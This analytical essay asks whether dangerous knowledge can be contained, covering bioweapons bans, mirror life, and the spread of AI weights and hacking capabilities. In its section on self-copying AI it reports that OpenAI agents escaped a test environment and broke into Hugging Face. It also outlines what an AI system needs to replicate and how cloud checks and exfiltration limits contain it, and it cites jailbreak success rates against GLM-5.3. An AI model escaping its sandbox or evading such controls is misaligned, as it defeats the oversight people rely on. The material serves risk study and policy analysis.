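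The absence of self-replicating machines does not refute Joy's claim about knowledge, because nobody knows how to build them. Relinquishment does not explain their absence either, since no government banned the research. Bacteria show that the laws of physics allow microscopic replicators, but it is still unknown whether they allow a tough artificial one that can live on almost anything.

Nielsen thinks people are too quick to ridicule gray goo. He writes that something like it has happened at least twice, when life began and when microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen. These events show that replicators can transform a planet, but the oxygen took many millions of years to build up. The gray goo in Drexler's scenario would be impossible to stop because it destroys the biosphere in days.

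### Nielsen's recipes for ruin

Nielsen restates Joy's worry without relying on any particular technology. He asks whether people will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning a simple and inexpensive set of instructions that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. This standard is stricter than KMD because it limits the skill and money required, as well as the materials. A method that only an experienced virologist could use would not qualify. He acknowledges that nobody knows of such a recipe today.

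He still expects that people will discover one if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would make the discovery come sooner. His main reason is that discoveries about nature have surprised experts before. Anyone who knew nothing of nuclear physics would have thought it impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each light enough for one person to carry. The example shows that intuition can be a poor guide to what is physically possible. It does not show that dangerous discoveries tend to be easy to use, because making the material for those lumps took one of the largest industrial projects in history.

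Nielsen acknowledges that his expectation comes partly from intuition, and he suspects that people's professional training influences whether they share it. He also argues that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings. A germ that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is immune, so a society could make some recipes harmless by preparing for them. The exceptions are what he calls dominant recipes, which no defence could stop. He thinks the only protection against those may be to hold back the research that leads to them. Joy proposed the same remedy in 2000, but for technologies he could name.

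### What would settle the question

For biology, the most useful evidence would come from repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and many more people. If 6.6 per cent of novices can complete the core tasks without AI, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Adding a third group with a human mentor and no AI would help even more. If the AI users did as well as the people with mentors, AI would be supplying the tacit knowledge whose scarcity has protected the world until now. If they received correct advice and kept failing, tacit knowledge would still be a real barrier. The trial should also include trained biologists, and some participants should complete the whole project instead of separate steps, still with harmless organisms.

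A reassuring result would apply only to the models tested, so it would soon be out of date. Few groups have tried to cause mass deaths with biology, so their failures are also weak evidence about what a more capable group could do. It would be more informative to track whether each essential step still depends on something a supplier can withhold, such as synthetic DNA or time in an automated laboratory. Joy's premise would be true of biology once a small group could complete every step without anything of that kind.

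Nobody can test whether knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction with nanotechnology until somebody builds, in a sealed laboratory, a machine that copies itself from common materials without a supply of specially made parts. Another group would then have to try to repeat the work from the published description alone.

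## Can AI software be kept from spreading?

Someone with the recipe for a dangerous virus still has to do the laboratory work, but anyone with a copy of a program can run it on a computer. Many people conclude that nobody can contain dangerous software. In July 2026 a writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the effort to keep dangerous AI models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to prepare for a world in which everyone has a powerful hacking model on their desktop computer.

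This claim conflates three kinds of spread. Developers learn ideas about how to build AI from one another, people copy the weights of a finished model, and a running system might copy itself to new computers without human help. An idea can spread to anyone who reads and understands it. Weights are useless without chips to run them on, and a system that copied itself would have to find such chips and keep using them without the owner noticing. Governments may therefore be able to prevent some kinds of spread but not others.

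### Kurzweil's computer viruses

In 2000, Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves, as evidence. He recalled early fears that they would destroy the networks they infected, but wrote that an "immune system" had evolved and was largely effective. He put the damage at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit of computers and communication links, but gave no source for the figure.

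The costliest self-copying program since then was probably NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military. In 2017 it spread from Ukraine through company networks around the world, and the White House put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. That would be a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computing if computing were worth 10 trillion dollars a year, or about an eighth of everything the world produced. This is plausible, so Kurzweil was not far wrong about viruses, even in a very bad year.

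Kurzweil's figure does not hold for cyberattacks in general. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that attacks of all kinds cost the American economy between 57 and 109 billion dollars in 2016. For even the lower estimate to be a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit, computing would have to have been worth about three times the country's annual output. Defences coped with the self-copying programs Kurzweil described, but attackers found other ways to do damage, and these losses include thefts by people who broke into particular networks without needing such programs.

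Kurzweil expected people to object that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He thought this strengthened his case, because people release viruses more readily when they are not deadly, and would respond far more intensely to a deadly replicator. But even an intense response may not eliminate a replicator. In 2009 a coalition of technology companies organised against Conficker, a self-copying program that had infected millions of computers. The coalition largely prevented Conficker's makers from using it, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried the program ten years later. Similar remnants of a deadly replicator would be more dangerous, because they could start the outbreak again.

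### Attack and defence in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks entirely by itself. The company limited access to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that anyone could download a model with similar strengths, GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They published their analysis through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

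Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, then tried GLM-5.3 on the Firefox web browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model broke into all six releases tested, for about 1,000 dollars each, although the whole project cost more than 100,000 dollars. The researchers spent a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser without a successful attack. They reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it.

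Both browsers now send out updates every week, but the successful attacks took less than two days to develop. Ament and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can send them to users. This is a small exception to Kurzweil's 2004 argument that restricting knowledge about computer viruses would have helped the attackers, since in the Firefox tests publishing the fix a little too early helped the attacker.

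In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thought the risks of AI hacking had started to materialise. He noted reports that emergency responders were under strain, but took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people and money were going into repairs. It is too early to compare the year's losses with Kurzweil's percentage.

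The defenders had their head start only because Anthropic did not release the weights of Mythos Preview. In this case, the kind of defence that Kurzweil preferred to a broad ban depended on withholding a technology, if only for some months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The usual measure of AI's spread is how long an open-weight model takes to match the score of the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was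 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

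Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached similar results with a different method. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks. It estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since then.

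The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 tests, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. If the private tests are more reliable, an estimate of three months is too low.

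### What a lag means in ability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model *L* months behind would have a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/3.6</sup>. If the best public models can manage tasks of 27 hours, an open-weight model three months behind could manage tasks of about 15 hours, and one six and a half months behind about 8.

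This calculation assumes that a lag on one set of tests also applies to task length. Mozilla, which favours open models, checked this more directly by fitting trends to METR's own data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months and the ratio of task lengths at 1.74. The ratio is low because, in Mozilla's fit, the task length for closed models doubles only every 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3.

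| Source | What it compares | Lag in months | Factor in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 3 | 1.8 |
| Mozilla | Task length | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 | 2.2 to 3.8 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 | 4.7 to 6.9 |

The factors in the last column all use METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. They measure how much shorter the tasks are, but not exactly how much easier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This mismatch between length and difficulty is smaller for today's models, because difficulty rises more steadily with length outside that range.

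The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. If the doubling time fell to two months, the newest model's time horizon would be 2.8 times as long as that of a model three months behind, up from 1.8 times. Defenders with the newest closed models would then have a larger advantage in ability, but still only three months to use it.

### Ideas pass between experienced developers

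AI companies already try to stop their ideas from spreading. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

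Secrecy of this kind has usually delayed rivals by months rather than years. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining how it was trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which reasons in a similar way, and published its method. Raschka puts R1's lag behind the best closed models at 130 days at release. Developers can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how it was made, by training their own model on its answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this.

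Chinese developers have kept up despite having fewer chips. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Given this difference, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead. These shares somewhat exaggerate the American advantage, because several American companies split those chips and use many of them to serve customers, and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. Still, the Chinese developers' results suggest that good ideas can make up for a serious shortage of hardware.

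The developers who keep up are experienced, though. When GLM-5.3 came out, Lambert asked how such a small model could match the leading American ones. His simplest explanation, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, was that Z.ai is very good at the work and has been developing this line of models since 2021. That experience resembles the tacit knowledge of weapon designers and virologists. Ideas about AI spread quickly among a few experienced teams with thousands of chips each, but this is only weak evidence that the ideas would be as useful to a small group working in secret.

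### Weights that nobody can recall

A model's weights are easier to copy than its developer's skills. GLM-5.3's weights are 320 billion numbers. At one byte each, they fit on a portable drive that costs less than many textbooks, and a fast office connection can transfer them in under an hour.

Weights have leaked several times. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but could do nothing about those already downloaded. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early Mistral model. In both cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders. Companies that keep weights on their own computers have a better record. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its weights do not seem to have leaked.

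Most of the spread measured by the lag involves no leak, because Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon trained their own models and chose to give them away. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, and was giving selected security partners access first. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

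A government could forbid such releases. Mozilla reports that the American government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would not have affected Z.ai or Moonshot, and it would have meant losing some of the benefits of open weights. AISI points out that open-weight models let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and do some kinds of safety research.

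Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model, block those who misuse it or improve its safeguards. AISI describes these options as "lost permanently", and people with the weights can often remove the safeguards that remain. Limits on large clusters of chips would not prevent people from running models they have downloaded. The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed would leave clusters of 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and each has enough memory to run about three copies of GLM-5.3.

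### Leading costs more while catching up costs less

A model's abilities become cheap even if nobody copies its weights. By Mozilla's figures, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. OpenAI guarded GPT-4 successfully, but that did little to keep its abilities scarce. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models of a year or less before.

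AISI found large price differences between models of similar skill. A long run in one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. On short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

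Meanwhile, the best AI models keep getting more expensive to build. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Fewer organisations can afford to train a leading model, so a government that wants to control AI has fewer to watch. But any particular ability, such as writing a working cyberattack, becomes affordable to more people every year. This supports Sastry and colleagues' suggestion that chip controls affect when people get an ability more than whether they get it.

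### A system that copies itself

An AI system that copied itself would combine the problems of leaked weights and computer viruses. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the skills such a system would need. The best models at the time could rent computers from cloud companies, write simple programs that spread by themselves and steal weights from poorly protected machines. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up copies that would keep running.

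Models have since become much better at breaking into computers. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the intrusion as an autonomous attack from start to finish. But a system that copies itself also needs hardware that can run it. NotPetya and Conficker were tiny programs that could run on ordinary office computers, whereas a copy of GLM-5.3 needs about five H100 chips. At the 2025 rental price of roughly two dollars an hour per chip, a single copy would cost nearly 90,000 dollars a year. Someone would have to pay for the chips, or their owner would have to overlook the unauthorised use.

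For this reason, a large AI system is at present easier to contain than a computer virus. Cloud companies can check who their customers are and disconnect them. Developers can also make it hard for a system to copy its own weights to outside computers. Anthropic said in 2025 that it limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights, so that stealing them would take long enough to raise suspicion.

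None of this helps much with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and instruct it to spread. Falling costs weaken the other barrier too. If a system with dangerous hacking skills could run on a home computer, it would have hundreds of millions of possible hosts, and Kurzweil's comparison with viruses would fit much better.

### Smuggled chips and scattered training

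Smuggling has badly undermined chip controls so far. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips.

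The number of chips smuggled matters more than whether smuggling happens at all. A group with 1,000 hidden H100 chips would need nearly 11 years for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but 140,000 such chips in one place could finish it in about four weeks. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and they went to China, whose government had no wish to stop them. If China signed a treaty, smugglers would have to hide from the police at both ends of the journey, and buyers would have to hide an electricity supply as large as a small town's.

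Developers might train one model across many places instead of building a large site. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly, and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that chips could do most of their work separately and exchange results about 500 times less often. A year later the company Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model on up to 112 H100 chips spread over three continents. That run used about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the number used in GPT-4's training.

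Scattering a training run across many sites makes it harder to see from a satellite, but it needs at least as many chips. If inspectors count chips as they leave the factory, they can tell that ten thousand are missing from the register whether those chips sit in one building or a thousand. Scattered training is therefore a serious threat to controls that look for large buildings, but less of a threat to those that track each chip.

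### How long controls might last

Training is the stage governments can police best, since it takes the most chips. How long that control lasts depends on whether ideas keep spreading. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If this continues and the group with 1,000 hidden chips learns of every improvement, it would do best to wait a little over two years for better methods and then train for about one. The delay would shrink from nearly 11 years to little more than three. It would be about five years at the slowest rate of improvement the researchers thought plausible, and about two at the fastest.

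This is long compared with the lags in the table, but it applies only to a group with very few chips. The lags are so short because many companies can legally train large models and give them away. If that continues, a hidden group has no reason to train its own model, because it can wait three to ten months and download one as good as today's best. Controls on training would add years of delay only if they covered every large developer and began before anyone had built the dangerous system. Joy gave the same reason for acting before discovery.

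Experiments could remove some of this uncertainty. Governments could pay a team to hide a few hundred chips and see how long inspectors take to find them with only the records and powers that a treaty would provide. Researchers could also test how many recent improvements in training a team could have discovered with a small cluster. If most of them required experiments on tens of thousands of chips, limits on chips would slow further improvements too, and the delay would be closer to 11 years than to three. To study systems that copy themselves, researchers could put an AI agent in a sealed network with realistic defenders and see whether it could start new copies faster than they could shut them down.

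## Do bans stop dangerous research or move it out of sight?

Kurzweil, More and Merkle argued that a ban obeyed only by responsible people makes the world more dangerous. Scientists and governments have given up several kinds of dangerous research since 1969, at least officially, so we can compare this prediction with what happened. A simple model of what must be true for their argument to hold makes that history easier to interpret.

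### When a leaky ban helps

Suppose that careful groups, which obey the law, and reckless groups, which don't, are both working on a dangerous technology. Four quantities matter:

- *C* is the yearly hazard from careful groups, meaning the chance that they cause a catastrophe in a given year.
- *R* is the yearly hazard that reckless groups would pose if nobody built defences.
- *d* is the share of *R* that the careful groups' defences would remove.
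- *s* is the share of *R* that a ban removes because reckless groups no longer have careful groups' open research to learn from.

Without a ban, the total hazard is *C* + (1 − *d*)*R*. A ban that only careful groups obey removes *C*, but it also removes their defences, so the total becomes (1 − *s*)*R*. The ban therefore lowers the total hazard when

*C* > (*d* − *s*)*R*.

With the invented values *C* = 0.01, *R* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.3, the total hazard without a ban is 0.08 a year. The ban raises it to 0.09 if *s* is 0.1, but lowers it to 0.075 if *s* is 0.25. Every reckless group ignores the ban in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much those groups depend on other people's work.

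Merkle's claim in the interview excerpted by the Foresight Institute, that an imperfect ban achieves nothing, is therefore false as a general rule. He would be right to expect harm if *s* were close to zero, for example because a finished design was already on the internet. But he left out the danger that the careful groups cause. With the invented numbers, a ban would help even at *s* = 0 if *C* were above 0.03, because those groups would then be causing more danger than their defences prevent.

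Bostrom doubted imperfect bans for a different reason, that one breach might be terminal. If the yearly hazard stays at 0.08, catastrophe comes after 12.5 years on average. A ban that lowers the hazard to 0.075 extends this to about 13.3 years, a gain of ten months. Bostrom was therefore right that such a ban cannot keep people safe indefinitely, and the extra time is valuable mainly if people use it to build a defence or find a safer way to do the work. If no defence is possible, *d* is zero, and a ban on careful groups lowers the hazard whatever the value of *s*, because there is no protection for it to take away.

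Some careful groups might carry on in secret, with less oversight than before. If a tenth of them did so and became five times as dangerous, they would add 0.005 to the hazard and cancel the benefit of the ban at *s* = 0.25. A narrow ban, however, can leave defensive research legal. If all the defences survived, even the ban with *s* = 0.1 would reduce the hazard, from 0.08 to 0.063.

### Biological weapons after 1969

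Joy called the American decision to abandon biological weapons a "shining example of relinquishment". He thought that such weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so the United States would be safer if it did not create them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* gives this reading some support. It finds it plausible that American planners feared a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile countries. The United States already had atomic bombs, so it was giving up a weapon it hardly needed. The article also points out that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. The example therefore did not involve the contagious, self-replicating weapons that worried Joy most.

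The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's written testimony for Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Countries could therefore continue to work on vaccines and other defences, but nobody had the right to check what else they were doing.

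The United States destroyed its biological weapons stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted its facilities. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme also included reserve plants that could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

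Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The decisive evidence came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's main research institutes, defected to Britain. The public did not learn his name until 1994, according to Leitenberg's co-author Raymond Zilinskas. American and British leaders and officials confronted the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying the programme, though Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew about it. According to a 2019 University of Maryland presentation, a Soviet deputy foreign minister told the official who brought him the written denial,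 "I know that none of what is written here is true."

Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992, under American pressure, that the programme existed, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Talks on access collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could be sure that the work had ended.

This case partly supports the argument that bans drive research underground, since one side kept its word while the other secretly built a huge arsenal. But the Soviet programme had begun in 1928 and was secret from the start, so the ban did not drive it underground. It is also unclear whether the American decision caused the programme to expand. For a time after 1969, an American double agent falsely told the Soviet Union that the United States still had a covert programme. *The History of the Soviet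 Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, reports that this may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. Leitenberg himself concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

Leitenberg's testimony also contains the best available evidence about *s*. He writes that almost every direction of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. Although it had dozens of secret facilities, the Soviet Union also seems to have copied technical details that American officials had carelessly published. By ending its programme, the United States stopped producing new material to copy, although it could not take back what was already in print. The evidence suggests that *s* was above zero,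 but its size is unknown because we don't know how much this slowed the Soviet programme.

Iraq's purchases helped expose its breach of the convention. It had signed in 1972 but secretly produced biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991. United Nations inspectors later found that it had imported far more nutrient medium for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in 1995 the government admitted to the programme. Inspectors can't count on a defection like Pasechnik's, but they can look for unusual purchases whenever a secret project depends on outside suppliers.

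### The gene-splicing moratorium

Biologists themselves organised the pause in gene-splicing that Dyson admired. Paul Berg and ten colleagues agreed on it in April 1974, and in July they published a request that scientists everywhere postpone certain experiments, such as those that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, turned these precautions into formal rules the next year.

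No violation of the moratorium is known. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of the scientists knew one another, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results. Some researchers did breach the formal rules once they were in force. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that researchers in San Francisco had used a DNA carrier before the government had certified it. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, took an experiment to Israel and Italy, where he treated patients with altered genes without his university's approval. A newspaper exposed him within months, and he lost research grants.

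Cline's case fits the prediction that bans move work elsewhere, but it involved only two patients. A much larger evasion was taking place in the Soviet Union, which had expanded its biological weapons programme to use the new molecular genetics. Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar conference. The rules agreed there could prevent accidents in universities, but they had no effect on a military programme that the other participants did not know about.

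Commercial demand for gene-splicing was strong, and Genentech, which used it to make human insulin, was founded in 1976. The American rules bound only laboratories with federal money, but companies generally followed them. They gave up little by doing so, because the pause was short and regulators began to relax the rules within a few years, as experiments did not reveal the dangers that Berg's group had feared. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a narrow, temporary limit, but it is little help in judging whether they would give up something valuable for good.

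### Edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had been trying to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the change on to their own children. China's own guidelines forbade such changes, as did the laws of many other countries and a European treaty of 1997 that China had not joined. Congress had blocked American regulators from considering such a trial. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead before scientists had settled the questions of safety and society had broadly agreed.

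He went ahead with a small team and, as a Chinese court later found, a forged ethics approval. A reporter for MIT Technology Review exposed the project after finding it in a public register of clinical trials. He released his own videos within hours, apparently expecting praise. In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Joy had relied on scientists to report their colleagues, but several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning and none raised a public alarm in time. His work was also unusually easy to discover, because he wanted to be famous for it. A clinic that sold the same service discreetly to rich parents would have no reason to register a trial or make videos.

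The scandal seems to have strengthened the restraint. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed a similar project in 2019, his country's health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Apart from a third child from He's own project, no other births of edited children were publicly known by the end of 2025. One reason is that few patients need editing, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by having their embryos screened.

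This may be changing. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that one of them, Preventive, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. Working there would be a clear case of a ban moving research to a more permissive country, though in the open. Breaking the ban might harm the children and perhaps their descendants, but it would not threaten everyone at once. In Bostrom's terms, heritable editing resembles ozone-destroying chemicals, for which imperfect rules may be good enough.

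### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each basic component, such as right-handed DNA. Mirror life would be built entirely from the opposite forms. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in 2019 to suggest exciting projects for the American government to fund, and mirror bacteria were a leading candidate.

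In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the fear that these bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise them either. The scientists called for a moratorium and public discussion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

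Glickstein (2026) wrote in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life did not yet exist in November 2026 and that scientists might be able to make it in 10 to 30 years. Holding off on mirror life is the closest people have come to what Joy wanted, which was to give up a discovery before anyone had made it. But this has been an easy test of restraint, because it has lasted only two years and nobody yet knows how to make mirror life.

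The restraint is mostly voluntary. The Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they will not fund the creation of mirror organisms, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium, according to the news site ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) hopes such commitments will lead to stronger government action. No government had passed a law against the research by September 2026, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

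The firmest rule so far is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, which bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Universities that take federal money must also report dangerous research funded by others. Scientists have to declare in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a proposal falls outside it. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy states that stopping all privately funded work would require a new law. It also generally permits research done purely on computers, which might one day include designing a mirror cell.

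Under the model, mirror life is a strong candidate for a ban. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that containment and defence might be impossible after the first successful experiment, whoever carried it out. If so, *d* is close to zero, and a careful laboratory could cause the disaster as easily as a reckless one. They also expect few reliable warning signs. They want the United States to work openly with China and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying. That promise would be foolish for an ordinary weapon, but it makes sense here because mirror life would endanger its makers as much as their enemies.

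The size of *s* depends on where scientists draw the line. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* explains that making a mirror cell would require mirror-image ingredients and a way to assemble a living cell from scratch. Scientists are working on both for good reasons. Mirror-image proteins, for instance, seem to last longer in the body and might make better drugs. A ban on the finished organism alone would leave nearly all of this research available to a reckless group.

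Many scientists regard a mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, as a key milestone. Some want research to stop before anyone builds one, while others consider it a useful tool that is still far from a living cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, wants the line drawn well before the final step, because even a slight violation of a last-moment limit could put the world at risk. At a meeting described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than sweeping global frameworks. A narrow line drawn early would be compatible with both views.

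The biochemist David Perrin doubts that the danger is so great. He told BBC Science Focus that some mirror-image molecules provoke strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. If he is right, defences are possible and *d* is higher. The ban would still block little useful work, since mirror bacteria have few known uses and research on most mirror molecules could continue. Scientists can also test his claims on those molecules without making a living organism.

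The American policy has greater drawbacks because it forbids funding for several kinds of experiment on ordinary pathogens as well as for work on mirror life. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, will stay suspended for now. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Other experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. This is Kurzweil's argument about defences, and it is much stronger against the restrictions on ordinary pathogen research than against the ban on mirror organisms.

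### How AI compares

| Case | What people gave up | Who could do it | Commercial demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | One use of biology | Mainly states | Almost none |
| Gene-splicing | A few experiments, for ten months | A small number of laboratories | Strong |
| Heritable editing | One use of a common technique | Many laboratories and clinics | Weak, but perhaps growing |
| Mirror life | One kind of organism | Nobody yet | Weak |

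All four restraints had a narrow target. Most also involved few people, and hardly anyone wanted to buy the products. Gene-splicing did have demand, but scientists had to wait only ten months. None of the cases shows that people will permanently give up a profitable technology with many uses.

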